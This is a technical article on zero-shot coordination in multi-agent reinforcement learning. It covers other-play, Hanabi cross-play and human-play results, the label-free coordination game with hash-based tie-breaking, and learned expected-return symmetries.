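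The agents must receive different relabellings. If Alice and Bob always had the same one, "hint green" would arrive as "hint green" in every episode, and the code would work. Hu and colleagues compare their method to domain randomisation, in which engineers vary irrelevant features during training, such as the camera angle for a program that recognises objects, so that the result does not depend on them. In other-play, the irrelevant feature is how the partner has broken the symmetries.

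### The Hanabi results of 2020

Hu and colleagues added other-play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), the self-play method whose agents had scored badly with one another. They also tested an auxiliary task designed for Hanabi, in which the network predicts whether each card is playable, discardable or not yet known to be either.

They trained twelve agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three random seeds per design. Every pair of agents trained with the same method then played 10,000 games. The results below are averages, and the third column leaves out the agent that did worst with the others:

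| Method | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 | 3.02 | 23.97 |
| SAD with other-play | 15.32 | 18.28 | 23.93 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 17.65 | 21.09 | 24.09 |
| SAD with both | 22.07 | 22.49 | 24.06 |

Other-play raised the cross-play score by almost 13 points, almost without lowering the self-play score. But the auxiliary task, which has nothing to do with symmetry, raised the cross-play score by about 15. Much of the original failure therefore cannot have come from colour codes alone. Hu and colleagues suggest that the auxiliary task encourages agents to act on literal information and on confident predictions. Adding other-play to the auxiliary task raised the score by more than 4 further points.

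These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since Forkel and colleagues have surpassed them without other-play, by raising the entropy coefficient.

The average of 15.32 combines two very different kinds of game, because most pairs of strangers either played well or failed completely. Muglich and colleagues measured how often the same agents lost all three lives in cross-play, which gives a score of zero. The plain SAD agents did so in 87.2% of games and the other-play agents in 30.8%. The games that the other-play agents did finish must therefore have averaged about 22 points (15.32 divided by 0.692).

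Performance also depended on network design. The other-play agents with the simplest network cooperated almost perfectly with one another, while agents with larger networks developed different strategies and did worse. Two designers who happen to use the same small network share more than the algorithm and list of symmetries that the problem allows, so the scores of those agents overstate how well other-play solves the problem as defined.

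The gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play could mean either that training failed to maximise the other-play objective or that agents maximised it and were still incompatible. Treutlein and colleagues suspect the second.

Muglich and colleagues found some evidence for the first. They modified trained agents to run the network on each situation under several colour permutations, translate the outputs back to the original colours and average them. This would not affect a fully equivariant network, but with ten permutations the other-play agents' cross-play score rose from 15.32 to 16.48, and their share of lost games fell to 24.6%. Training with shuffled labels had evidently left some dependence on particular colours. Correcting for it recovered only about one point of the gap, although averaging over all 120 permutations might have recovered more.

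Hu and colleagues also tried k-level reasoning, in which the first agent learns to play with a partner that moves at random, and each later agent learns to play with the one before it. After ten levels, the best cross-play score was 6.87. A related method, in which each agent learns to play with all the earlier ones, reached 2.48. Hu and colleagues remark that both methods would also fail in the lever game. Cui and colleagues later got competitive results from k-level reasoning in Hanabi by training all the levels at the same time, so the poor scores in 2020 do not rule out the approach.

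Training agents in groups of four seemed more successful, but it did not remove the problem that other-play addresses. Agents from two separate groups scored about 20 points together, against 23.4 within a group. Hu and colleagues examined the policies and found that the two groups used colour hints in very different ways. The difference did not show in the cross-play score because the agents seldom gave such hints. People found these agents hard to play with.

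### Tests with people

Hu and colleagues then tested whether an agent that plays well with relabelled copies of itself also plays well with people. They recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order, and was told nothing about either. The other-play agent was the best of those trained with both other-play and the auxiliary task. The self-play agent came from the earlier research on SAD. To reduce the effect of luck, they used each deck twice, once with each agent, and with a different person each time.

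Teams with the other-play agent averaged 15.75 points, compared with 9.15 for teams with the self-play agent. On matched decks, the other-play agent won 15 times, tied twice and lost three times. Leaving out the ties, a result at least this one-sided would occur about 4 times in 1,000 if the two agents were equally good.

The advantage is large, but the test does not show how much of it other-play caused. The two agents came from different training set-ups, and no group played with an agent that differed only in the use of other-play. Hu and colleagues call the results preliminary. They also mention a hand-written program from 2017 that was designed to play well with people. It averaged about 15 points, although under different conditions.

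In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues criticised the test for using only one game per agent and for measuring the score but not the players' experience. They had 29 people play three games with the same other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. The scores did not differ significantly, but the players clearly preferred SmartBot and generally had a negative view of the other-play agent. Scores also rose from the first three games to the second three, probably because the players were learning, an effect that a single game with each agent would largely miss.

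In a larger experiment, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), 241 people each played with two of eight agents. The other-play agent had the highest average score when paired with unrelated AI agents (16.4 points), but people again rated it low as a teammate. Its ratings were similar to SmartBot's, so the clear preference for SmartBot in 2021 may not be reliable. Agents trained with off-belief learning, which limits what an agent may read into its partner's moves, were among the highest rated.

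Part of the reason may be that the other-play agent sometimes plays cards that are already known to be unplayable. Players in the experiment could press a button when a move seemed questionable. Across all the agents, 43% of the presses that followed an agent playing a card were about a card already known to be unplayable. Shuffling the colours does not discourage such moves, because they are mistakes under any permutation.

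### Conventions that break no symmetry

Other-play removes a convention only if some mapping in Φ would change it. In the 2020 experiment, one of the agents trained with other-play but without the auxiliary task used every colour hint, whatever the colour, to tell its partner to play the fifth card in its hand. Permuting the colours turns this rule into itself. For any such policy, φ(π²) is the same as π², and so

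J_OP(π) = J(π¹, π²)

The other-play value then equals the self-play score, so other-play, like self-play, will favour the convention if it helps the pair in training.

Suppose another run settles on "any colour hint means discard your first card". This rule is also unchanged by every permutation of the colours and works perfectly between partners who share it. If paired, the two agents would misread each other's colour hints throughout the game. Since no mapping in Φ turns playing into discarding, neither agent has trained with a partner like the other. The agent with the fifth-card rule was in fact the worst partner for the best agent trained the same way.

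Some of the surviving habits are harmless. Hu and colleagues found that their other-play agents tended to use colour hints to tell the partner to keep a card, or to prepare for a later hint about rank. Experienced players do not usually play this way, but the habit is easy to understand.

In some games, such as one with ten identical levers, agents using other-play can still only guess. Benintendi and colleagues point out more generally that removing arbitrary conventions does not by itself give agents something to coordinate on. Their method adds a signal from within the episode, based on what both agents are paying attention to.

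## The label-free coordination game and the problem of ties

Other-play assumes that separate designers share no labels, but the 2020 paper left this assumption informal. Treutlein and colleagues made it precise in 2021 by defining a game in which the designers are the players. They found that other-play is not the best rule these designers could agree on, because several policies can tie for best under other-play but fail when paired with each other. They repaired the method and proved the new version optimal, but concluded from the repair that their definition does not capture the purpose of zero-shot coordination.

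### Two descriptions of one game

Two programmers who implement the same game may number its parts differently. Their programs then contain different Dec-POMDPs, although the game is the same. An isomorphism is a dictionary that translates one description into the other. For two Dec-POMDPs D and E with the same horizon, it consists of one-to-one maps, written together as f. They match each agent in D with an agent in E, each state with a state, and each agent's actions and observations with those of its counterpart. The translation must leave four things unchanged:

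- *Transitions:* P_E(f(s′) | f(s), f(a)) = P_D(s′ | s, a)
- *Observations:* O_E(f(o) | f(s), f(a)) = O_D(o | s, a)
- *Rewards:* R_E(f(s), f(a)) = R_D(s, a)
- *Starting states:* b_E(f(s)) = b_D(s), where b is the probability that the game starts in a given state

A symmetry is an isomorphism in which D and E are the same Dec-POMDP. Rewards must match exactly, so a copy of a game with all rewards doubled is not isomorphic to the original, even though policies rank in the same order in both. Treutlein and colleagues accept this limitation to keep the definition simple.

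Suppose that two agents each pull lever 1 or lever 2, and earn 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. A second programmer numbers agent 2's levers the other way round:

| Levers pulled (agent 1, agent 2) | Reward in the original | Reward in the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1, 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 2, 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2, 2 | 1 | −1 |

In the copy, the agents seem to need different levers, but only the numbers have changed.

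An isomorphism also translates policies from one description to the other. If agent i in D takes action *a* after history τ with some probability, its counterpart in E takes f(a) after f(τ) with the same probability. The policy "both pull lever 1" becomes "agent 1 pulls lever 1 and agent 2 pulls lever 2" in the copy above. Treutlein and colleagues call the translated policy, f(π), the pushforward of π. They prove that every course of play is as likely under π in D as its translation is under f(π) in E, so the two policies have the same expected return.

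If a game has symmetries, there is more than one correct dictionary for translating a policy from the copy back to the original. The lever game has four symmetries, because one can exchange the levers or not and exchange the agents or not, so it has four dictionaries. Any two dictionaries differ by exactly one symmetry of the game, and the rest of the theory depends on this.

### The game between designers

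The label-free coordination game, or LFC game, starts from a true problem D, which has one designer for each agent. Treutlein and colleagues call the designers principals. The game has five steps:

1. Each designer independently receives a random relabelled copy of D. In every copy, the states, actions and so on carry the numbers 1, 2, 3 and upwards, and all possible copies are equally likely.
2. Each designer trains a full joint policy on their own copy.
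3. An isomorphism, drawn at random from all the correct ones, translates each joint policy back into the terms of D.
4. The first designer keeps the policy for agent 1, the second keeps the policy for agent 2, and so on. They discard the rest.
5. The agents play one episode of D together, and every designer receives the team's return.

A designer's strategy in this game is an entire learning algorithm σ, which takes in a copy and puts out a joint policy, possibly a different one each time. With two designers, the payoff is

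U(σ₁, σ₂) = E[ J(f₁(π₁)¹, f₂(π₂)²) ]

As before, the subscript gives the designer and the superscript gives the agent's place in the game. The average covers the random copies, the random translations and the chance events in training.

The LFC problem is to find the algorithm σ with the highest payoff when every designer uses it. The problem can cover a set of games, but an algorithm is optimal for the set only if it is optimal for each game in it, so Treutlein and colleagues analyse one game at a time.

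Conventions that depend on numbering, such as pulling the lowest-numbered of the best levers, do not work under these rules. Each designer can find that lever in their own copy, but it could correspond to any of the best levers in the original game.

The 2020 proof assumed that a learning rule must select every relabelled version of a policy equally often. In the LFC game, this follows from the rules. The random translation back to D applies a symmetry of the game to whatever policy a designer's algorithm produces. Every symmetry is equally likely, and the designer cannot undo this step.

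The copies differ only in their names, so each designer still knows the true rules and rewards. *Noisy ZSC* (Anwar, Wan and colleagues, 2023) treats uncertainty about the problem as a separate difficulty.

### Other-play with interchangeable players

Treutlein and colleagues also had to widen other-play, because the equivalence mappings of 2020 do not cover every relabelling that the LFC game allows. Those mappings require all agents to have the same actions and observations, they permute them in the same way for every agent, and they never exchange the agents themselves. The new version drops all three restrictions. Its objective for two agents is

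J_OP(π) = E[ J(φ₁(π)¹, φ₂(π)²) ]

where each φ is an independent random draw from all the symmetries of the game. If φ₁ exchanges the agents, agent 1 follows the policy that π intended for agent 2.

When two places in a game are interchangeable, designers can no longer rely on a division of roles. Treutlein and colleagues give an example with two actions. The team earns −½ if both agents take the first action, −1 if both take the second, and 1 if they choose differently. A self-play pair earns 1 by giving each agent its own action. Under other-play, neither agent knows which role it will have, so each ends up taking either action half the time, and the average return is

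(−½ + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 1/8

The agents do slightly better if both take the first action with probability 4/7, which earns 1/7.

The best policy in this example has to be random, but every Dec-POMDP has a deterministic policy that is optimal in self-play. Designers therefore cannot always find the best other-play policy by running an ordinary self-play algorithm on a modified game, as they could with the 2020 version. Treutlein and colleagues instead used a policy gradient method, which adjusts the action probabilities directly.

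### The two-stage lever game

The counterexample to the 2020 claim is the two-lever game from the table above, played twice. After the first round, each agent sees which lever the other pulled. The team earns 1 for each match and −1 for each mismatch.

Two policies are of interest. In both, each agent pulls a random lever in the first round. If the agents fail to match, they choose at random again. The policies differ only in what the agents do after a match:

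- *Repeat:* both agents pull the same lever again.
- *Switch:* both agents change to the other lever.

Each policy works well with itself, but mixing them turns every success in the first round into a failure in the second:

| First round | Repeat with repeat | Switch with switch | Repeat with switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match (probability ½) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Mismatch (probability ½) | −1 + 0 = −1 | −1 + 0 = −1 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
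| Average return | ½ | ½ | −½ |

The zeros in the second row are averages, since two random choices match half the time.

No policy has an other-play value above ½. In the first round, random relabelling makes each agent equally likely to pull either lever, so the average reward is 0. After a match, the team can earn at most 1. After a mismatch, the two agents are in mirror-image positions, since each has pulled one lever and seen its partner pull the other. Relabelling therefore gives both of them the same probability p of staying with their own lever. They match if one stays and the other moves, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Their average reward is

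2p(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)² = −(1 − 2p)²

This is never above 0, and it equals 0 only when p = ½. (The paper's appendix gives the value as 0 for every p, but this error does not affect the result.) The highest possible total is therefore ½ × (1 + 1) + ½ × (−1 + 0) = ½, which both policies reach.

They are also the only two ways to reach it, because the agents must either both repeat or both switch to be certain of earning 1 after a match, and relabelling rules out any other difference between policies.

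The 2020 proof fails because it assumes that other-play has a single best policy. Relabelling removes every preference for a particular lever, but a symmetry renames the levers once for the whole episode, not separately for each round. Once the agents have matched, they therefore agree on which lever is "the lever we just pulled" and, because there are only two, which is "the other lever". Exchanging the lever numbers leaves "repeat" and "switch" unchanged, so other-play never pairs an agent that repeats with one that switches during training.

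Whether there is a tie depends on the number of levers. With ten, a pair that has matched can repeat its lever but cannot agree on one of the other nine, so repeating is the only optimal policy. Treutlein and colleagues consider it a good solution. With three levers there is no tie either. After a match the agents repeat, and after a mismatch they can both move to the one lever neither has pulled.

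The cost of a tie depends on how often training produces each policy. If an algorithm learns "repeat" with probability α and "switch" otherwise, the average return of two independent runs is

½(2α − 1)²

This is ½ if α is 0 or 1, but 0 if the algorithm learns both policies equally often. An algorithm that learned "repeat" nine times out of ten would average only 0.32. Treutlein and colleagues prove more generally that any algorithm that sometimes learns one policy and sometimes the other maximises the other-play objective but is not optimal in the LFC problem.

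### Breaking ties

Designers may not be able to solve this by using the same program and random seed, because each of them trains on a copy of the game with different labels. Changing the labels changes the data that the program learns from, which probably has the same effect as changing the seed. Training may then lead to "repeat" on one copy and "switch" on another. The theorem covers this case too.

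Treutlein and colleagues instead let the designers share a tie-breaking function, which gives every finished policy a score. Among the policies that do best under other-play, each designer picks one with the highest score. The scores must not depend on labels, so corresponding policies in two copies of a game must have the same score. Two policies must have different scores unless they are equivalent, which means that random relabelling turns both into the same mixture. For example, "always pull lever 3" and "always pull lever 7" are equivalent when those levers are interchangeable.

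A tie-breaking function can have a sensible basis. It could prefer the policy under which the agents' actions are most strongly correlated, which in the two-stage game is "repeat". It could also prefer whichever policy training finds most often. The function in the experiments has no such basis, and works as follows:

1. Train K policies with other-play, using a different seed for each.
2. Play many episodes with each policy, drawing new random relabellings each time, and record what happens.
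3. Rewrite each record in a normal form that contains no labels. The first item of each kind to appear becomes 0, the next new one becomes 1, and an item that appears again keeps its number.
4. Feed the rewritten record into a neural network that turns it into a single number. The network is never trained. Its weights are random, but every designer generates them from the same seed.
5. Average these numbers over all the episodes, and over all ways of ordering the agents, to get the policy's score.
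6. Keep the policy with the highest score.

If both agents pull lever 1 twice, or both pull lever 2 twice, the normal form of each agent's moves is 0, 0. If they match on either lever and then both switch, it is 0, 1. The normal form therefore shows whether the agents repeated or switched, but not which lever they started with. Treutlein and colleagues call the network's outputs hash values, after hash functions, which assign a practically unique key to each piece of data.

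A random network can break ties because two policies that really differ produce some courses of play with different frequencies. Each policy's score is an average of random numbers, weighted by these frequencies, and two different sets of weights give exactly the same average with probability zero. The formal proof uses a slightly different function, whose hash values also depend on the description of the game. The proof assumes that there are finitely many best policies, counting equivalent ones as one, and that policies which are not equivalent differ in the play they actually produce.

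### Why the repaired method is optimal

Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play with tie-breaking is optimal in the LFC problem, and that its payoff there equals the highest possible other-play value. They also prove that it is an equilibrium, so no designer can gain by being the only one to use a different algorithm.

The first step is to show that the method reaches the highest other-play value. Since the scores do not depend on labels, all designers choose corresponding policies in their own copies of D. Translating these policies back to D may add different symmetries, but other-play already averages over them. The payoff is therefore the other-play value of the chosen policy, which is the maximum.

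The next part shows that no shared algorithm can do better. Suppose every designer uses some algorithm σ. Over all the random copies, translations and training runs, each agent in D plays a mixture of policies, and the draws for different agents are independent. Any such mixture produces the same play, with the same probabilities, as a single policy that makes random choices at each step. Because the copies are random, no symmetry of the game changes this policy, so its expected return equals its other-play value, which cannot exceed the maximum.

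The last part shows that no designer can gain by switching alone from the agreed algorithm. Suppose one could gain by switching to another algorithm, σ′. Now let every designer in an interchangeable position switch to σ′ with a small probability p. Usually nobody switches and nothing changes. Sometimes exactly one designer does, and the team gains. Two or more may switch together and do badly, but the probability of this shrinks with p², so for a small enough p the gains outweigh the losses. This shared plan would then beat the optimal one, which is impossible.

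The upper bound in this theorem is the value of the widened objective, which also averages over exchanges of agents. When agents are interchangeable, the 2020 objective can overestimate what designers can earn in the LFC game. In the two-action example above, that objective allows each agent to take its own action and earn 1, while designers who share an algorithm can earn at most 1/7. The original method therefore needed both a fuller set of symmetries and a rule for choosing among the policies that reach the maximum.

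### The experiment

Treutlein and colleagues tested the method in the two-stage game and in the asymmetric lever game, which has three rounds and three levers per agent. In the first two rounds, the team earns 1 if both agents pull lever 1 or both pull lever 2, and −1 otherwise. In the last round, the team earns 1 if agent 1 pulls its third lever, whatever agent 2 does. This extra task makes the agents distinguishable from the start.

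For each game they trained 320 policies with other-play and divided them into 10 sets of 32. Each set stood for one designer, who chose the highest-scoring of K policies. They then measured cross-play between the ten choices, and repeated the procedure with 20 different seeds for the hash network. With K = 1 there is nothing to choose from, so the method is plain other-play. The table shows the average cross-play scores:

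| K | Two-stage game (maximum 0.5) | Asymmetric game (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.03 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 1.96 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 1.97 |

Almost all the policies were close to optimal under other-play, so the low scores in the top row come from pairing policies from different runs, not from poor training. In the two-stage game, 51% of the runs fell into one group of compatible policies and 49% into the other, which is almost exactly the split that gives a predicted average of 0.

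The scores rise with K because a designer can choose the favoured policy only if training has produced it. With two trained policies, at least one is the favoured kind about three-quarters of the time, and the formula above then predicts an average of 0.125, close to the measured 0.14. A game with many tied policies would need a much larger K. With a hundred equally likely ones, a set of 32 would include the favoured policy only about 28% of the time.

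The experiment simplified the LFC game by training all policies on the same description of it and using random symmetries instead of relabelled copies. The two procedures give the same result if the training method treats all labels alike. Treutlein and colleagues expect randomly initialised networks to meet this condition, but they leave a proof to later research.

### Ties and the gap in Hanabi

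Treutlein and colleagues ran no experiments on Hanabi, but they suggest that ties may explain the 8.6-point gap between other-play's self-play and cross-play scores in that game. If the gap comes from ties rather than from a failure to maximise the objective, better training would not close it.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Conventions such as "any colour hint means play your fifth card" stay the same however the colours are permuted, just as "repeat" and "switch" stay the same when the levers are swapped. Other-play agents with the simplest network also cooperated almost perfectly with one another, as we would expect if a shared design led every run to the same convention.

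The gap fell to 2 points when the agents also learned to predict which cards were playable. This extra task changes neither the game nor its symmetries, so it cannot remove any ties. But it could have acted as an informal tie-breaker by steering every run towards conventions based on what the cards are known to be. Alternatively, it could have helped training find better policies. The self-play score rose by only 0.13 points while the cross-play score rose by almost 7, so the agents became much more compatible across runs without playing much better with their own partners. This favours the tie-breaking explanation.

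Strictly, though, the 2020 agents cannot have been tied for the optimum, because they had not maximised the other-play objective. Forkel and colleagues later trained agents that scored about 24.5 both with their own partners and with agents from separate runs. Policies that score this well across runs must have an other-play value close to 24.5, and the 2020 agents scored about half a point less even in self-play.

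A weaker form of the explanation remains plausible. Training in a large game stops at one of many near-optimal policies, and these can be as incompatible with each other as policies that tie exactly. The gap would then have both proposed causes. Better training would help if it led all runs to the same policy, but a higher other-play value alone would not guarantee this.

### The case against the formalism

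Having found an optimal solution to the LFC problem, Treutlein and colleagues reject it as a solution to zero-shot coordination. They have two objections.

The solution is an arbitrary agreement, since the theorem holds for any valid tie-breaking function, however senseless. In the two-stage game, Treutlein and colleagues regard "repeat" as the reasonable choice, but only 4 of their 20 hash networks selected it. With the other 16, the designers coordinated equally well by having their agents abandon a lever that had just worked. A stranger who did not know the hash network's seed would have no reason to expect that switch.

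The assumption of no shared labels was supposed to exclude such private conventions, but in the LFC game it excludes only those that refer to labels. Designers can still agree on a seed before they know which game their agents will play, and the best algorithm takes advantage of this. Aiming for higher payoffs in the LFC problem would therefore favor algorithms that rely on the kind of prior agreement that zero-shot coordination is meant to do without.

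Such an agreement is acceptable in some settings. A central authority could recommend one tie-breaking function to everyone, even if joint training was impossible and no labels were shared. Designers might also share a natural bias, such as a preference for simple policies, which would justify "repeat" without any announcement.

The other objection is that sometimes no tie-breaking function helps because none of the best policies is sensible, as in the asymmetric lever game. If the agents fail to match in the first round, they are sure to match in the second if one stays and the other moves. The extra task in the last round lets the agents tell themselves apart, so every best policy specifies which agent moves. There are four kinds of best policy, since either agent may be the one that moves, and the pair may repeat or switch after a match. Two agents earn 2 on average if their policies are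 of the same kind, 1 if they differ on one of these points, and 0 if they differ on both.

Treutlein and colleagues consider it arbitrary which agent moves. They would prefer both agents to choose at random after a mismatch, as in the two-stage game. Two such agents that also repeat after a match earn 0 + ½ + 1 = 1.5 over the three rounds. No optimal algorithm for the LFC problem can learn this policy, because the maximum is 2. Other-play does not produce the policy either, so a tie-breaking function cannot select it.

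This objection is weaker than the one about arbitrary agreements. Suppose that everyone repeats after a match, but each designer independently picks which agent should move, with equal probability. Half the pairs agree and earn 2, and half disagree and earn 1, so the average is again 1.5. Choosing at random is therefore no better on average than guessing the partner's convention, and it is worse if one convention is more common. The extra task could also provide a reason for a convention, for example that the agent without the task should adapt. In the experiment, about 60% of all runs produced policies in which agent 2 moves. Whether the assignment of roles is arbitrary depends on what one expects the partner to find natural, which cannot be determined from the rules of the game.

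### A revised definition

Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the definition must rule out more than shared labels. In their revised version, designers may agree on high-level ideas for a learning algorithm, but not on implementation details such as random seeds, parameters or code. Each designer then writes their own program and trains an agent on a randomly chosen environment. This rules out a hash network with an agreed seed. An agreement to "prefer policies that repeat what has worked" could still be allowed, since designers can express it in words and apply it to many games.

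They acknowledge that the line between an idea and a detail is vague, and their own methods show how hard it is to draw. Rewarding randomness in the agents' choices during training is a general idea, but they set the strength of this reward to 0.5 after trying four values. They chose a high value partly so that agents would choose evenly among actions wherever the choice made no difference, so that training would produce fewer distinct policies and leave fewer ties to break. Designers who used the same idea with a different number might end up with different sets of policies. Similarly, the rule of preferring the policy that training finds most often is easy to describe, but the policy it selects depends on the training program.

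The LFC problem has an exact objective, so one can prove that an algorithm solves it. The revised definition is closer to the purpose of zero-shot coordination but has no such objective, because nobody has specified mathematically which agreements count as ideas. It also requires a different kind of test, because two runs of one program differ only in the seed.

Treutlein and colleagues also consider changing the notion of symmetry instead of breaking ties. Ties arise in the two-stage game because its symmetries relate too few policies to one another. But a notion that treats too many policies as interchangeable would prevent agents from coordinating where they could. Treutlein and colleagues leave open whether some notion in between would make tie-breaking unnecessary.

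## Which symmetries the partners are assumed to share

One way to deal with ties is to change the notion of symmetry, as Muglich and colleagues do in *Expected Return Symmetries*. They define other-play for any set of relabellings Φ that forms a group. Applying every relabelling in Φ to a policy π produces a set of policies, which they call the equivalence class of π and write as [π]. For two agents, the objective is then

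J_Φ(π) = E[XP(π, π̃)], with π̃ drawn uniformly from [π]

An agent trains only with partners from its own equivalence class, so a designer who chooses Φ also chooses the partner class.

### Too few relabellings and too many

If Φ contains only the identity, the relabelling that changes nothing, then [π] contains only π and other-play becomes ordinary self-play. At the other extreme, if Φ contains every one-to-one mapping of policies onto policies, the partner could follow any policy, and most policies are poor. The agent would then learn a best response to a partner that acts at random.

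Both extremes fail in the game with nine levers that pay 1.0 and one that pays 0.9:

| Levers that Φ permutes | What the agent learns to pull | Average return with an agent from another run |
|---|---|---|
| None | One of the 1.0 levers | 1/9 |
| The nine that pay 1.0 | The 0.9 lever | 0.9 |
| All ten | One of the 1.0 levers | 1/9 |

When Φ permutes all ten levers, the training partner pulls each of them equally often and matches the agent's choice one time in ten. A 1.0 lever then earns 0.1 on average and the 0.9 lever earns 0.09, so the agent avoids the 0.9 lever, the only one that a stranger could single out.

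Muglich and colleagues give two criteria for a good Φ. The policies in the class of an optimal policy should be diverse enough to represent the partners an agent may meet. They should also be about equally good, because an agent need not prepare for partners that no sensible designer would build. Self-play does not meet the first criterion, and permuting all ten levers does not meet the second.

A group can meet both criteria and still be useless. Suppose Φ contains every mapping of policies that leaves "both pull lever 3" unchanged. The class of that policy then has no other members, so the policy earns the full 1.0 in training and every designer selects it. Choosing this Φ amounts to agreeing to pull lever 3. Muglich and colleagues rule out such groups because designers must choose their method before they know the game, so they need a general recipe that produces a group for any game.

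### Symmetries of the return

The recipe that Muglich and colleagues propose compares returns instead of rules. It uses policies that mostly take good actions but sometimes try others:

π(a | τ) = exp(Q(τ, a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q(τ, b)/α)

Q(τ, a) is an agent's expected return if it takes action *a* after history τ and everyone follows π from then on. The temperature α sets how often the agent tries inferior actions. The optimal policies are the exploratory policies with the highest return in self-play. An expected return symmetry is a relabelling of states, actions and observations that turns every optimal policy into an optimal policy. The group of expected return symmetries contains every ordinary symmetry of the game.

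The definition requires policies to explore because a policy that never explores could do anything in situations it never reaches, so the test would not limit how a relabelling treats those situations. The form of exploration also matters, because if the policies took all inferior actions equally often, exchanging any two of them would pass the test, however different their consequences.

A small example shows how the new group can be larger. Two agents each choose action 0 or action 1. If both choose 0, the team earns 1 immediately. If both choose 1, the team earns 1 on the next step instead. If they choose different actions, the team earns nothing. Swapping the two actions is not a symmetry of this game, because it changes when the reward arrives and which state comes next.

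It is an expected return symmetry, however. Let x be the probability that each agent chooses 0. Choosing 0 then earns x on average and choosing 1 earns 1 − x, since only the total counts. An exploratory policy must therefore satisfy

x = exp(x/α) / [exp(x/α) + exp((1 − x)/α)]

One solution is always x = ½. If α is below ½, there are two more, one on each side of ½. At α = ¼, they are about 0.98 and 0.02. These two policies have the same return, higher than at x = ½, and swapping the actions turns each policy into the other.

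Under the game's own symmetries, one run could settle on 0 and another on 1 without either having trained with the other kind of partner. The larger group of expected return symmetries prevents this. But if training exchanges the partner's actions half the time, every policy in this game has an other-play value of exactly ½, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. Designers could instead agree to take the earlier reward whenever totals are equal, which would earn 1 every time without referring to labels. The game's own symmetries allow this rule, but the expected return symmetries treat the early and late rewards as interchangeable.

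### How designers learn the relabellings

Ordinary other-play needs a list of symmetries from outside. Expected return symmetries can come from experience with the game, in five steps:

1. Train several self-play policies with different seeds, then freeze them.
2. Choose two actions to exchange.
3. Train a neural network to translate the observations so that the frozen policies, with those two actions exchanged, still earn as much as possible.
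4. Repeat this for other pairs of actions and keep the relabellings that preserve the return best.
5. Train a new policy with other-play, using the relabellings from step 4.

Each designer does all of this alone. Two partners therefore arrive with different versions of Φ, each learned from a different set of policies.

Two-player Hanabi has 20 actions, so there are 190 pairs to exchange. Each designer trained six self-play policies, tried 64 random pairs and kept 11 relabellings. The training also rewarded relabellings that still worked when combined with others, and penalised those that did not undo themselves when applied twice, because relabellings that form a group can be combined and undone.

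The learned relabellings form only an approximate group. The self-play policies that supplied the training data averaged 24.04 points. When Muglich and colleagues applied the relabellings to six other policies, the average return was 23.32 after one relabelling, 22.16 after two in succession and 20.94 after three. In an exact group of expected return symmetries, the return would not fall. The method is also sensitive to its starting point, and the network has to begin by leaving observations almost unchanged.

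### Results in Hanabi and Overcooked V2

Muglich and colleagues compared three groups of five Hanabi agents. All used the same basic training algorithm, independent PPO, in which each agent gradually makes the actions that worked well more likely:

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| Other-play with the 120 colour permutations | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| Other-play with 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 |

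Agents trained with the eleven imperfect, learned relabellings did far better than agents trained with the 120 exact colour permutations. This is likely because the learned relabellings can swap actions of different kinds, such as a colour hint and a rank hint, while a colour permutation only swaps colours. Agents trained with the learned relabellings have therefore probably practised with a wider range of conventions.

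The agents still used conventions, though. The best agent with learned relabellings regularly treated a rank hint as a signal to play the fifth card. The best agent with colour permutations did something similar but less consistently. Part of the gain may therefore come from separate runs settling on the same convention, which would not help a partner who does not know it.

The 11 relabellings also did not make the agents fully respect the group of expected return symmetries. The full group includes all 120 colour permutations, so if the agents had respected it, averaging their decisions over those permutations during play would have changed nothing. Instead, the averaging raised their median cross-play score from 22.03 to 22.50.

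The second large test used Overcooked V2, a game in which two agents cook and deliver soups in a shared kitchen and each may lack information the other has. For this game, Muglich and colleagues learned the relabellings differently, by taking two self-play policies and searching for a relabelling of one that made it work well with the other. This method assumes that some of the policies are relabelled versions of one another.

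In the one kitchen layout tested, the self-play agents averaged 162.33 with their training partners and 6.74 in cross-play. Agents with learned relabellings averaged 27.81 with their training partners and 15.8 in cross-play. Their cross-play score was more than double that of the self-play agents, but still less than a tenth of what the self-play agents scored with their training partners. The gap narrowed mainly because scores with training partners fell by about five-sixths. This is much weaker evidence for the method than the Hanabi result.

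### Three levers and two

A two-round game with three levers shows what symmetry can achieve. In each round, both agents pull a lever, and after the first round each sees which lever the other pulled. The reward here is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, which fits the paper's formula and result, although its text mentions −1 for a mismatch.

Without labels, the agents match one time in three in the first round. They then repeat the lever after a match, or both move to the one unused lever after a mismatch. The second round therefore always succeeds, and the expected return is

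⅓ × 2 + ⅔ × 1 = 4/3

With −1 for a mismatch the same policy is best and earns 2/3.

In this game the expected return symmetries are just the six permutations of the levers. Five designers each trained 20 self-play policies and searched for relabellings, and all five found exactly those six.

The method fails when one lever is removed, because "repeat" and "switch" from the two-stage lever game remain tied. To turn one policy into the other, a symmetry would have to swap the levers in the second round only, but an expected return symmetry, like an ordinary one, applies to the whole episode. Muglich and colleagues acknowledge this limit of relabelling actions and observations. Their larger group of symmetries helps when policies differ by a relabelling that does not preserve the game's rules, which is not the case for "repeat" and "switch".

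### Renaming the levers between rounds

Treutlein and colleagues compare other-play with Harsanyi and Selten's game-theoretic solution to equilibrium selection, which allows more renaming. Harsanyi and Selten's framework splits each player into separate decision-makers, one for every history the player might face. A symmetry can permute each decision-maker's actions separately, as long as no payoff changes. In a two-round lever game, the rewards in the second round do not depend on the first, so a symmetry can rename the levers differently in each round.

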